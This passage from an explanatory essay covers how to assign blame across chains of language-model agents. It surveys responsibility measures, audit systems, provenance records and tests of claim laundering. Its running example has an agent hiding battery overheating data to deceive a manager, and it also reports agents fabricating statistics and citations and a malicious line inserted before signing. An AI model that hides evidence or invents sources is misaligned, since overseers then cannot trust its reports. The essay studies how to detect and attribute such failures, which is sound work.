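One solution is to use what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor knew, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. Likewise, if B could see that C had skipped eight of its last ten checks, the appropriate figure for B might be 0.8, not 0.3. (All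 these probabilities are illustrative.)

Neither figure measures deception. If B hides the overheating to win approval but thinks the trick has only a 10 per cent chance of working, it gets a lower degree of blame than a careless B that thinks C seldom checks. Chockler and Halpern say that capturing intention would require a more detailed model of what the agent wants.

### Shares that add up

An insurer dividing a loss needs shares that add up to the whole. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and assigns each participant a share equal to its average marginal contribution.

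For a chain, let *v*(*S*) be how far the probability of a false output falls when we correct the mistakes of every agent in a group *S*. We correct the agents one at a time, credit each with the further fall it brings, and average the results over every possible order. With *n* agents, agent *i*'s share is the sum, over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

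where |*S*| is the number of agents in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the agents in *S* come before *i*.

In the skipped-check case, correcting either agent is enough to prevent the loss, so whichever agent we correct first gets all the credit. In the two-summariser case, both agents must be corrected, so the second gets all the credit. Each agent comes first in half the orders, so each agent's share is 1/2 in both cases. The insurer can use the Shapley value to split the bill, but not to determine whether either agent could have prevented the loss alone.

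Shares calculated from replays are often unequal. Suppose the original chain always produces a false output, correcting B alone reduces the rate of false outputs to 10 per cent, and correcting C alone reduces it to zero. Correcting B lowers the rate by 0.9 if we correct it first and by nothing if we correct it second, so B's share is the average, 0.45. Correcting C lowers the rate by 1 if we correct it first and by 0.1 if we correct it second, so C's share is 0.55. An agent that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) establishes the same property for its Shapley-based measure.

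The Shapley value depends on every combination of agents, whereas a degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way for an act to become decisive. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) compares Shapley values with a similar, simpler measure, which depends only on the smallest combination in which part of a system is decisive. The simpler measure ranks a part that is decisive in one combination of size three above a part that is decisive in hundreds of combinations of size four. The Shapley value reverses that ranking, which seems more reasonable if we want to know how much each part matters in general.

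Testing every possible group of agents takes a lot of computation. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but ten form 1,024, and each group may need a hundred reruns to estimate a rate. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids these reruns. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the earlier statements it relied on. The method then works out which groups of agents were enough to support each part and uses this to calculate each agent's share. On medical questions answered by three agents, it needed 85.7 per cent fewer model calls than testing every group, and it ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.814 (1 would mean identical rankings).

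The shortcut is less suitable for B, which deleted the words "not confirmed", because no statement in the final sentence rests on those missing words. Jiang and colleagues themselves found cases in which an agent contributed little to the meaning of the answer but had a large effect when it failed. I expect omissions to be among the hardest cases for any method that traces only what agents put in.

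There may be no ideal formula for dividing blame among several agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of assigning blame when agents act in turn, and concludes that the desirable properties of such a method conflict with each other.

### Harm that no single agent could have prevented

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people contributed. In the two-summariser case, B can truthfully say that its omission made no difference because D also left out the doubt, and D can say the same about B, yet the two agents together caused the false claim.

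Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, offer a number that reveals this situation. Their synergy residual compares the effect of dealing with all the agents at once with the sum of the effects of dealing with each alone:

*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − the sum of *v*(each agent alone)) / *v*(all agents)

In the skipped-check case, correcting either agent alone removes the false claim, so *ρ* = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. In the two-summariser case, both agents must be corrected to remove it, so *ρ* = (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

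| | Skipped check | Two summarisers |
|---|---|---|
| Could either agent have prevented it alone? | yes | no |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley shares | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Synergy residual | −1 | 1 |

A residual near 1 means that the combination of agents produced the harm and no single agent could have averted it, which gives a regulator reason to examine whoever designed the combination. The residual is also useful when somebody has deliberately spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents, since this lowers each agent's individual effect but raises the residual. The residual has no lower limit. In a chain of ten agents, any one of which could have prevented the harm, it is −9.

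Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the residual or studied it in chains that mix the two structures. The two-summariser case becomes such a chain once we count C. C could have prevented the false claim by repeating what it received, so *v*(C) is 1 and the residual falls from 1 to 0. A residual of 0 would indicate that the agents were individually decisive, but B and D still were not. The Shapley shares also change, to 2/3 for C and 1/6 for each summariser. An investigator should therefore state which agents the calculation covers, and run it with and without the last agent.

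A high residual isn't evidence of wrongdoing either. Developers often run two agents on the same task in case one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues warn that this setup has the same structure as a deliberate attempt to spread responsibility.

How agents make decisions also affects whether any of them is responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three factories that choose where to dump waste and may kill the fish in a lake. It finds that having the factories decide at the same time is probably the worst option for making individuals responsible. Two summarisers working in parallel are in a similar position. If D had instead worked after B, with orders to check B's line and the power to correct it, D alone could have prevented the false claim.

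### Separating cause from breach of duty

None of these numbers distinguishes an agent that broke a rule from one that did its job. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an auditing system that borrows four questions from the law of negligence: what the agent's duty was, whether it breached that duty, whether its conduct made a difference to the outcome, and how bad the harm was.

Audita requires agents to sign every message and cite the earlier messages they acted on. After a harmful outcome, it works as follows:

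1. It follows the citations back from the harm to find the messages that led to it.
2. It discards any message whose effects never reached the harm.
3. It gives the remaining messages a degree of responsibility.
4. It reruns the system without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal makes the harm less likely.
5. It checks each agent's messages against duties that the operator registered in advance.

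The answers can differ for the same agent. Suppose D wrote a summary without the doubt, against its orders, but C never opened it, so D breached its duty but caused nothing. Now suppose another agent, E, forwarded A's message to B unchanged. E breached no duty, but removing its message would have stopped the claim from reaching the manager, so E gets a degree of 1.

Audita marks E as a conduit. It reruns the relay with a clean input, and if the output is also clean, the error came from somewhere else. In Du and Chen's test case of an error passing down a chain, every agent has a degree of 1, the faithful relays are labeled conduits, and only the agent that introduced the error is in breach. Without that label, a table of degrees would not distinguish the relays from the originator. This problem arises because Audita removes messages. If we instead compare each message with a better one that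 the agent could have sent, a faithful relay gets a degree of 0 for the error.

Du and Chen also had to adapt the formula for the degree of responsibility because they use Halpern's newer definition of a cause. Sardianos and colleagues argue that 1/(*k* + 1) no longer applies under this definition, because *k* counts events with changed values and the definition allows no such events. Du and Chen instead divide 1 by the number of events in the smallest joint cause plus the number of events they had to hold fixed. B's and D's omissions form a joint cause of two events, so each still gets 1/2.

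### Testing Audita

Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models solving maths problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers each produced an answer, an aggregator combined the answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. They injected faults modelled on common failures and ran three sets of 480 problems.

In nearly all the bad outcomes, a solver's error and an aggregator's failure to stop it were joint causes. The paper gives the proportion as 95 to 98 per cent, but its counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give a range of 91 to 98 per cent, and 95 per cent overall. The high proportion partly reflects the design, because an aggregator with a duty that would have prevented a failure becomes a joint cause whenever it neglects that duty. A chain without such an agent might have fewer joint causes. But many real chains end with a checker, and for these a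 method that names only one culprit will usually leave out a responsible agent.

The researchers then measured how far each method's answers were from the correct degrees of responsibility, adding up the differences across agents:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
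| Audita with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Some of Audita's advantage comes from how Du and Chen defined the correct answers, which they based on degrees of responsibility and breaches of duty. Shapley values measure neither, so they would differ from these answers even with perfect data. They still had a lower error than Audita when the teams used the smallest model (0.041 against 0.111). Audita also depends on being able to rerun the system. On the Who&When benchmark, whose logs are fixed, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of runs, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for model judges.

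More worryingly, model judges named a culprit in all 300 simulated accidents in a robot facility where an outside event caused the harm and no agent was at fault, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita blamed no agent in any of them. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, and a newer judge might do better. Still, anyone who asks a model "which agent deceived the manager?" should first test it on chains in which none did. In variant 4, where every agent followed its orders, a judge that always names a culprit could easily pick C.

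The simulations also cover structures that may be rare in practice. Du and Chen compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, and whenever there were several failures, each was necessary for the accident. None of the records resembled the two-summariser case. Language model chains may differ, since two copies of one model with the same instructions could easily make the same omission.

### Why a verdict needs a stated standard

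Dropping "not confirmed" was a breach if B's duty was to keep every hedge, but not if its duty was to be brief. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8 per cent of the findings of culpability flipped. An operator who writes the duties after an incident can therefore choose who looks guilty, so an investigator should use the instructions that were in force at the time.

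Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard that relies only on the record can both clear every dutiful agent and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

Suppose A reads the test record carefully, follows all its instructions, and reasons consistently to the conclusion that cooling makes the pack safe. The pack then catches fire. A standard that clears all dutiful agents must clear A, and a standard that faults every harmful wrong output must fault A, so no standard can do both. The second part of the proof explains why a more refined standard wouldn't help. Distinguishing A's wrong verdict from a right one reached with equally careful reasoning would require determining whether the pack is safe, which was A's job.

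This also explains why Audita did slightly better without the correct answers to the maths problems. When it had the answers, it blamed solvers that had followed every rule and made an honest mistake. Such solvers are not culpable under the researchers' definition.

A search for deception should clear honest mistakes, but this can also benefit a deceiver. If B had the same input, orders and output in variants 2 and 4, Audita would give the same verdict on both, because its duties concern what an agent wrote, not why. An investigator would still have to change the agent's incentives to tell the two variants apart.

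People with access to a record can also manipulate it, and an honest record can have gaps. Audita reports a range when evidence is missing, because a single number would hide the uncertainty. If D's summary is missing in the two-summariser case, B's degree of responsibility lies between 1/2, if D also left out the doubt, and 1, if D included it.

### How people and models judge responsibility

Formulas for responsibility are useful to a manager or a court only if people accept their answers, and human judgements only partly match them. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) discusses a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man, and each shot alone would have killed him. Because no single shot was decisive, the formula gives each marksman a degree of responsibility of 1/3. An inquest found that all three had fired lawfully, so they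 were not blameworthy even though each was a cause of the death.

Lagnado and colleagues propose that people judge a person's responsibility by how close that person came to making a difference, which the degree of responsibility measures, and by how important the person seemed before anyone acted. An experiment that varied both factors supported their model.

This could narrow the difference between the two battery cases. In the skipped-check case, either B or C could have kept the claim honest, so neither seemed essential beforehand. In the two-summariser case, B and D both had to keep the doubt, so each seemed essential. People might therefore hold B and D more responsible than their degrees of 1/2 suggest. Sardianos and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure consistently matched human participants' judgements.

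People may judge an AI agent more harshly than the person who instructed it. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human set a harmless goal and an AI used illegal means to achieve it. Participants rated the AI higher than the human on causing the harm, deserving blame for it and being able to foresee it. An operator who tells B to "help good products get approved" might benefit from this tendency, even if they expected B to hide test failures.

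Language models have their own biases in assigning responsibility. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models to assign credit or blame to two people trying to lift a box. The force each lifter contributed was their strength multiplied by the percentage of it they used. People assign responsibility according to how hard each lifter tried and how much harder they could have tried, but most of the models relied mainly on force. The difference appeared mostly when the lift failed, and larger models were closer to people. Even the newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old.

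By analogy, a model judge might focus on C, which contributed most to the false sentence, and overlook a checker that contributed nothing because it didn't try. This is speculative, since lifting a box is very different from relaying a claim, but it is easy to test with made-up chains of agents.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are inside one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame separately. The models agreed only partly with human experts, and larger models agreed more.

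Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which two experts agreed, so the results provide little evidence about disputed cases. Their list of factors that affect such judgements is still useful for checking an investigator's report: whether the agent acted deliberately, was free to act otherwise, knew or should have foreseen the result, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. A degree of responsibility measures at most one of these factors, the ability to prevent the result.

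### A verdict on the four variants

If we score only the claim that tests confirm the pack is safe, variants 2 and 4 give identical numbers. In both, correcting either B or C would have removed the claim, so each agent has a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2, and the residual is −1. But B deceived the manager in variant 2 and nobody did in variant 4, so the table lists cause, breach and deception separately.

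The degrees compare each agent's message with a better one it could have sent. A's degree in variant 4 is 1 if B would have passed on the overheating count and C would then have left out its claim, and 0 otherwise. In variant 3, A and B have a degree of 0 if C would have written the same thing whatever they sent. In the table, an agent is in breach if it disobeyed its orders, wrote something it had no basis for, or left out important facts that its orders didn't lead it to omit. If agents also had to keep every hedge, B would be in breach in variants 1, 3 and 4 as well.

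| Variant and agent | Degree of responsibility | Breach of duty | Deceived the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A invented the test | 1 | yes | if the invention served a goal |
| 1: B | 1 | no | no |
| 1: C | 1 | no | no |
| 2: A | 0, since B would have hidden the count too | no | no |
| 2: B hid the data | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2: C | 1 | no | no |
| 3: A | 0 or 1 | no | no |
| 3: B | 0 or 1 | no | no |
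| 3: C held a contrary record | 1 | yes | if it would have told the truth with approval certain |
| 4: A | 0 or 1 | no | no |
| 4: B followed orders | 1 | no | no |
| 4: C followed orders | 1 | no | no |

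## Passing sources along with claims

The manager in the battery example read "tests confirm it is safe" and could not tell that this came from A's guess. An investigator can find this out later from the logs. A developer can also make it visible while the chain is running by having each agent pass on a record of where a claim came from along with the claim.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) uses a record with five fields. The table shows these fields for the battery claim, with illustrative numbers.

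| Field | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | probably safe if cooled | safe if cooled | may be safe if cooled, but no test has confirmed this |
| Support status | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Source | battery test record | battery test record | battery test record |
| Evidence | "3 of 60 cells overheated, cause unknown" | same quotation | same quotation |
| History | A inferred the claim from the source | B removed "probably" | C put the doubt back |

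B still shortens the claim, as instructed, but C can now see what B removed and what the claim is based on. If C wrote "tests confirm it is safe", that would be a new claim with its own record, and C would have no evidence to enter in it.

The status "unknown" comes from *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), which describes a system for checking research hypotheses. The other three statuses are "supported", "contested" and "refuted". A's claim is unknown because the test record neither shows nor rules out that cooling makes the pack safe. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of evidence tracing that current systems often confuse having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing a source that supports the claim. The test record is relevant to the pack's safety, but it doesn't support A's verdict.

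Ordinary code can check some of these fields. The system in *Beyond Self-Critique* rejects any claim marked "supported" that has no quotation from its source. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to the requirements in a user's request. Its code discards any requirement whose supporting quotation doesn't appear word for word in the request. A similar check would catch A in variant 1, because there is no test record to quote.

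A check on quotations wouldn't catch B in variant 2 if B could choose the quotation, since B could accurately quote that 57 of the 60 cells stayed cool. Having code copy the source and evidence from A's handoff, and letting B edit only the claim, is safer. B could still write a misleading claim, but C would see the overheating count beside it. Variant 3 needs another rule, because the contrary record is in C's own files and no earlier agent could have listed it. C would have to list every source it consulted, including those that count against its answer.

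### Five agents with and without a record

Cao and Dou tested their record on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted. A's verdict is a claim of this kind. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. The agents either exchanged plain text or received the five fields and returned them as structured data. A separate model judged whether each output meant the same as the original claim. The table shows the percentage of outputs that did.

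| Chain | After the first agent | After the fifth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models, plain text | 93.5 | 31.3 |
| Five different models, with the record | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| One model throughout, plain text | 74.7 | 62.7 |
| One model throughout, with the record | 98.1 | 97.0 |

With five different models, 20.7 per cent of the final outputs contradicted the original claim when the agents passed on plain text, compared with 2.1 per cent when they used the record. The share of equivalent outputs fell most at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, from 79.3 to 41.6 per cent. The models always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral relayed the claim poorly or the first three agents had left it text that was easy to misread.

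All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably lose less in plain text, as Zeng's experiment with work briefs suggests, so a record would help them less.

It is also unclear which part of the record helped. A field for the claim may encourage a model to copy the sentence, whereas a request for a "verified summary" encourages it to write a new one. Cao and Dou didn't test a record with only the claim, and they leave the contribution of each component to future work. If copying explains most of the effect, a developer could get much of the benefit by telling agents to repeat the claim word for word, but C would then have no source to show the manager.

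The records themselves survived less well than the claims. Cao and Dou counted a record as preserved at a given stage if the agent returned valid data with the status, source, evidence and history it had received. When one model ran the whole chain, agents preserved 84 to 94 per cent of records at each stage. If failures at different stages were independent, about 60 per cent of records would survive all five:

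0.905 × 0.843 × 0.919 × 0.936 × 0.915 ≈ 0.60

Cao and Dou did not measure how many records survived the whole chain. From their figures, it could be as few as 52 per cent, if no record failed twice, or as many as 84 per cent, if the same records kept failing. For the chain of five different models, whether the same records kept failing makes little difference, because Mistral preserved only 64.6 per cent of records and the others preserved nearly all of them. About 64 per cent must have survived throughout.

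A record can fail this test because its step count is wrong, so a failure doesn't always mean the source was lost. Still, these losses are a good reason to copy the fields with code, which can do it perfectly, rather than rely on a language model.

### Many pages with one weak source

Somebody still has to decide what the support status should be, which is difficult when many sources repeat the same claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that apparent agreement goes back to a single weak source. Its 100 scenarios are about invented subjects, so no model could already know the answer. In one, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze. Four authoritative-looking pages give it as 924 °C, all citing the same blog, whose author melts scrap in a garage furnace and admits that the figure is "just a hunch". GPT-4o-mini replied that the figure was well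 established and widely documented across multiple sources.

Jiao and colleagues call this laundering. GPT-4o-mini did it in 96 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-4o in 72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did it in at most five scenarios each. These five models still accepted 79 to 100 per cent of matching claims that had independent primary records behind them, so they weren't simply cautious about everything. The six models that laundered most appealed to agreement between sources in 79 per cent of the answers in which they called a weak claim established.

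Some of the good scores depended on the original page sounding unreliable. In another test, every page had the same neutral style, and only two citations differed between the version with one origin and the version with two. GPT-5.5 labelled the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 with two. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 68 and 75 cases, so who had cited whom made little difference to its answers. In the battery example, B's line sounds quite reliable. If B and a second summariser both passed on A's guess, a model like Haiku could easily count them as two confirmations.

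Seeing the structure of the citations doesn't always stop a model from laundering a claim. GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 of 30 claims when it received a complete list of which page cited which, but none when it was told that each claim had a single unverified origin. A handoff should therefore include the judgement about the source as well as the citation links.

### Which agent is at fault when the label is missing

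The handoff experiment in *LaunderBench* closely resembles what happened between B and C. One copy of GPT-4o read the five pages and wrote a short summary, and a second copy answered the user without seeing the pages. When also asked to label the claim's origin, the first copy correctly identified a weak or circular origin in 97 of 100 scenarios. The second copy called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers when it received only a summary. When the label was attached, it did so in 3 answers, all with wrong labels.

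The second copy is therefore the wrong agent to blame for most of the 76 answers, although it wrote the words that would mislead the user. It saw only a summary, which was usually confident, and it stopped overstating the claim once it received a correct label. The first copy left the doubt out of its summary, as B did.

The result doesn't show that the first copy deceived anyone. It could recognise a weak origin when asked, but it may not have considered where the claim came from while writing an ordinary summary, and nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to mislead. Much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed a handoff with no place for the label.

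The same explanation doesn't work for every model. GPT-4o-mini labelled only 23 of the 100 weak origins correctly, and attaching its own labels still left 73 laundered claims. Its main problem was failing to recognise weak origins, which a better handoff can't fix.

A label also makes later failures easier to attribute. If C receives the status "unknown" and writes "tests confirm", C can't blame B for hiding the doubt. If the status is "supported" but the test record doesn't support the claim, the investigator should look at whoever set the status. The label doesn't show why the agent went wrong in either case, so investigators still need the tests of belief and intention.

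Models can correctly identify which source is more reliable and still not use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models two conflicting sources with different track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on which source it chose. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. In two other Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, a structured record with a principle for weighing the evidence made choices 39 and 47 percentage points more sensitive to reliability than the record alone. C's instructions should therefore explain what each status permits, for example that C may write "tests confirm" only if the status is "supported" and the evidence quotes a test.

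### Grading every agent in the chain

A record shows who handled a claim, but not how far to trust them. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, faced this problem with human narrators. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, adapts their method to AI agents. It has four main rules:

- **Graded transmitters.** Every source, program, model and person that handles a claim has a grade: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. An agent has a separate grade for each subject, and a new version of a model starts without one.
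- **Weakest link.** A chain is only as good as its lowest-graded member. If the record of any step is missing, the whole chain counts as weak.
- **Corroboration.** A second chain that makes the same claim can raise its grade, but only if the chains are independent and at least one meets a minimum standard.
- **Separate check of the content.** Even a perfect chain can carry a false claim, so the system also compares the claim with what it already holds.

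The chain's overall grade and the content check determine what happens to a claim. Suppose the source and A are reliable, B has no grade yet, and the content check is inconclusive on whether the pack is safe if cooled. Raja's rules would hold the claim for a human reviewer. If C then wrote "tests confirm" and the check showed that this contradicted the test record, the new claim would also go to a reviewer, however good C's grade was.

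The weakest-link rule is easy to explain, but it ignores the length of the chain. If three agents each pass on 90 per cent of claims correctly and their errors are independent, only 73 per cent of claims reach the end undamaged, yet the lowest grade is the same as for a single agent. Raja recognises a version of this problem, in which the same agent handles a claim twice, but the software doesn't yet penalise it.

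The grades must also come from tests or audits. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a system that gave work to whichever agent rated its own quality highest. When some agents exaggerated, the average quality was 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing agents at random.

### What happened when Raja tested the scheme

Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and ran them through simulated chains. Four transmitters damaged the claims at known rates, with errors such as swapped digits or a dropped "not". Two were versions of a text-extraction program, of which the newer damaged 1 per cent of claims and the older 18 per cent. The other two were models that processed the extracted text and damaged 2 and 15 per cent. Raja used 30 per cent of the claims to work out the grades and the rest to test the system.

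The scheme correctly graded the transmitters with fault rates of 1, 2 and 15 per cent, without access to the list of damaged claims. It then quarantined all 4,057 test claims that had passed through the rejected model, 29 per cent of the total. This shows that the software applied the rule, but at the designed fault rates, between 70 and 84 per cent of the quarantined claims would have been undamaged.

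The worst transmitter, the old extraction program, never received a grade. Raja attributes this to the program handling too few of the claims used for grading. That is puzzling because, according to the study, extraction programs were assigned to claims uniformly at random. Whatever the cause, the same problem could arise in real chains. Grading each subject separately leaves less evidence for each grade, so an agent that rarely handles battery reports could be very unreliable with them without anyone noticing.

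A second failure prevented the most important comparison. Raja wanted to compare the system's error rate with that of a system that relied on confidence scores, with both releasing the same share of claims. The comparison was to start at 20 per cent, but the new system released at most 4.8 per cent, because its content checker compared words rather than meanings and gave no result for most sentences. None of the released claims was damaged, but a simulated reviewer who never made mistakes had helped select them. The confidence scores were also a weak baseline, since Raja's software had generated them before damaging the claims, and they contained almost no information about the damage.

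The textbook claims overlapped too little to test corroboration in the same experiment, so Raja tested it on other collections. The system raised the grade for all 603 matching pairs of sentences from two versions of Wikipedia and all 104 from two physics textbooks. It also correctly did not raise the grade in eight cases designed to fail, such as two chains that used the same family of models, but Raja ran these only on the Wikipedia material. The tests show that the rule works as written, but not that the claims it upgraded were more likely to be true.

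### When two reports count as two

Corroboration is useful only if the chains could have gone wrong separately. Two summaries of A's line are not independent, because both repeat any mistake A made. Two laboratories that tested different packs with their own equipment are much closer to independent. Many cases fall in between. Two engineers who read the same thermometer, for example, share its faults but not each other's misreadings.

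A simple rule is to count each source once, however many agents repeat it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this rule in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using invented cases in which two sources each produced three reports and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. Because they set the probabilities, they could calculate exactly how confident a model should be.

Counting each source once gave the correct answer when a source's three reports were copies. When the reports shared a source name but had independent errors, this rule discarded useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 of these cases, which made their estimates worse. The rule also worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the errors were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

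For the battery chain, the source field should therefore identify the measurement, not just the organisation behind it. An entry such as "Test record 1, cells 1 to 60" lets C recognise when two summaries describe the same test and when a second test by the same laboratory is partly new evidence. Counting a copy as new evidence would be the more dangerous mistake here, so C should treat reports as copies when the record doesn't show whether they are.

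### Wrong labels and false sources

Agents can pass along a wrong label as easily as a right one. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1-mini as a poor labeller, and it described 41 of the 100 weak origins as independent primary sources. Four models, including GPT-4.1-mini itself, then wrote answers from its labels. They called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers based on wrong labels and in none of the 236 based on right ones. If A had marked its guess as "supported", B and C could have followed every rule for using the record and still misled the manager. Both would have acted in good faith, so the search for deception or error should start with A's label.

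Developers should therefore test the labelling agent on both weak and strong claims before relying on it. Nine of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tested made no mistakes on either kind. Mistral 7B also caught all 100 weak claims, but only because it called almost everything weak, including 95 of the 96 well-supported claims. Labelling real evidence is harder. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an agent matched independent labels on 67.6 per cent of 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with missing, mixed or contrary evidence, but also 295 of the 900 with proper support.

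Agents also misreport their sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three multi-agent systems that search the web and write reports with citations. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in it. About 30 per cent of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. In another system, the final agent repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models made up 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited.

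Code can catch an invented address by trying to open it, but somebody has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim. Passing on the original wording makes that check easier. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of extracts from single documents contained mistakes, compared with 70.8 per cent of notes that combined several. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the final agent the extracts instead of the notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the gain is uncertain, but it fits Liu's finding that most of the damage comes from summarising summaries.

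A digital signature can prove that nobody changed a record after an agent signed it, but not that the record was right. In *Signed but Not Safe*, one malicious line inserted before signing raised the share of tasks in which the system violated a user's requirement from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with Gemma 4 12B. In every such case, the requirements were already wrong when the system signed them.

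### What records cost

A record can save tokens or use more of them, depending on what it replaces. In *LaunderBench*, having Claude Opus 4.8 read the pages and answer directly cost $12.80 per thousand questions. Having it write a summary and a label instead cost $11.30, and a cheaper model could then write a thousand answers from them for another $0.09. The saving grows if several agents use the same label, because only one of them has to read the pages. But GPT-5 mini was also good at judging these sources and much cheaper than Opus, so a developer with a single question might do better to have GPT-5 mini answer directly.

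In the battery chain, the record's five fields take up several times as much space as the three-word line from B that they replace. An operator who wants brevity could exempt the record from B's word limit, or have B pass on a short identifier that C can use to look up the record. The identifier uses fewer tokens, but it helps only if C opens the record. The support status is only one word, so it should stay in the message itself.

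## Passing doubt along with claims and letting later agents check

A source record shows where a claim came from, but not how close the agent came to claiming something else. Agent A could send the same words whether it was nearly sure that cooling makes the pack safe or only narrowly preferred that verdict to two others.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to choose one of three web searches. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same search both times, so the next agent cannot tell from that text which case it is in. Often, an uncertain decision then reaches later agents in a clean form, such as a fluent answer, and they trust it more than they should. The paper calls this confidence laundering.

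Confidence laundering doesn't require a bad motive. When B cuts A's hedge and writes "safe if cooled", it launders A's doubt, whether it made the cut to save space or to get the pack approved.

### Ways to carry doubt

A could attach its doubt to the claim in at least four ways (the numbers are illustrative):

- **Hedged wording:** "probably safe if cooled, not confirmed".
- **A confidence number:** "safe if cooled, 60 per cent".
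- **Competing alternatives:** "60 per cent that cooling prevents the overheating, 30 per cent that the cells have a fault cooling won't fix, 10 per cent something else".
- **Internal state:** some of the numbers the model computed while writing its answer, which go straight into the next model without becoming words.

Shi and colleagues tested three of these, leaving out the competing alternatives. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web to answer questions that require combining several facts. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers labelled the model uncertain about a question if its answers had many different meanings. A predictor then tried to infer this label from the contents of the handoff. The predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so guessing would score 0.5.

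| Handoff | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a confidence number | 0.667 |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 |
| Answer and internal state | 0.874 |

Words conveyed much more than a number, and any two agents can exchange them. Internal state worked best, but the next model has to be able to use it, and a developer who rents a model from another company often can't access it. People can't read it either, so if A's doubt reached C only in this form, an investigator reading the log couldn't tell what C had been warned about. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a readable summary.

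The experiment measured whether a predictor could detect the doubt, not whether a later agent made better decisions with it. It also equated uncertainty with giving varied answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times counted as certain.

### Is one number enough?

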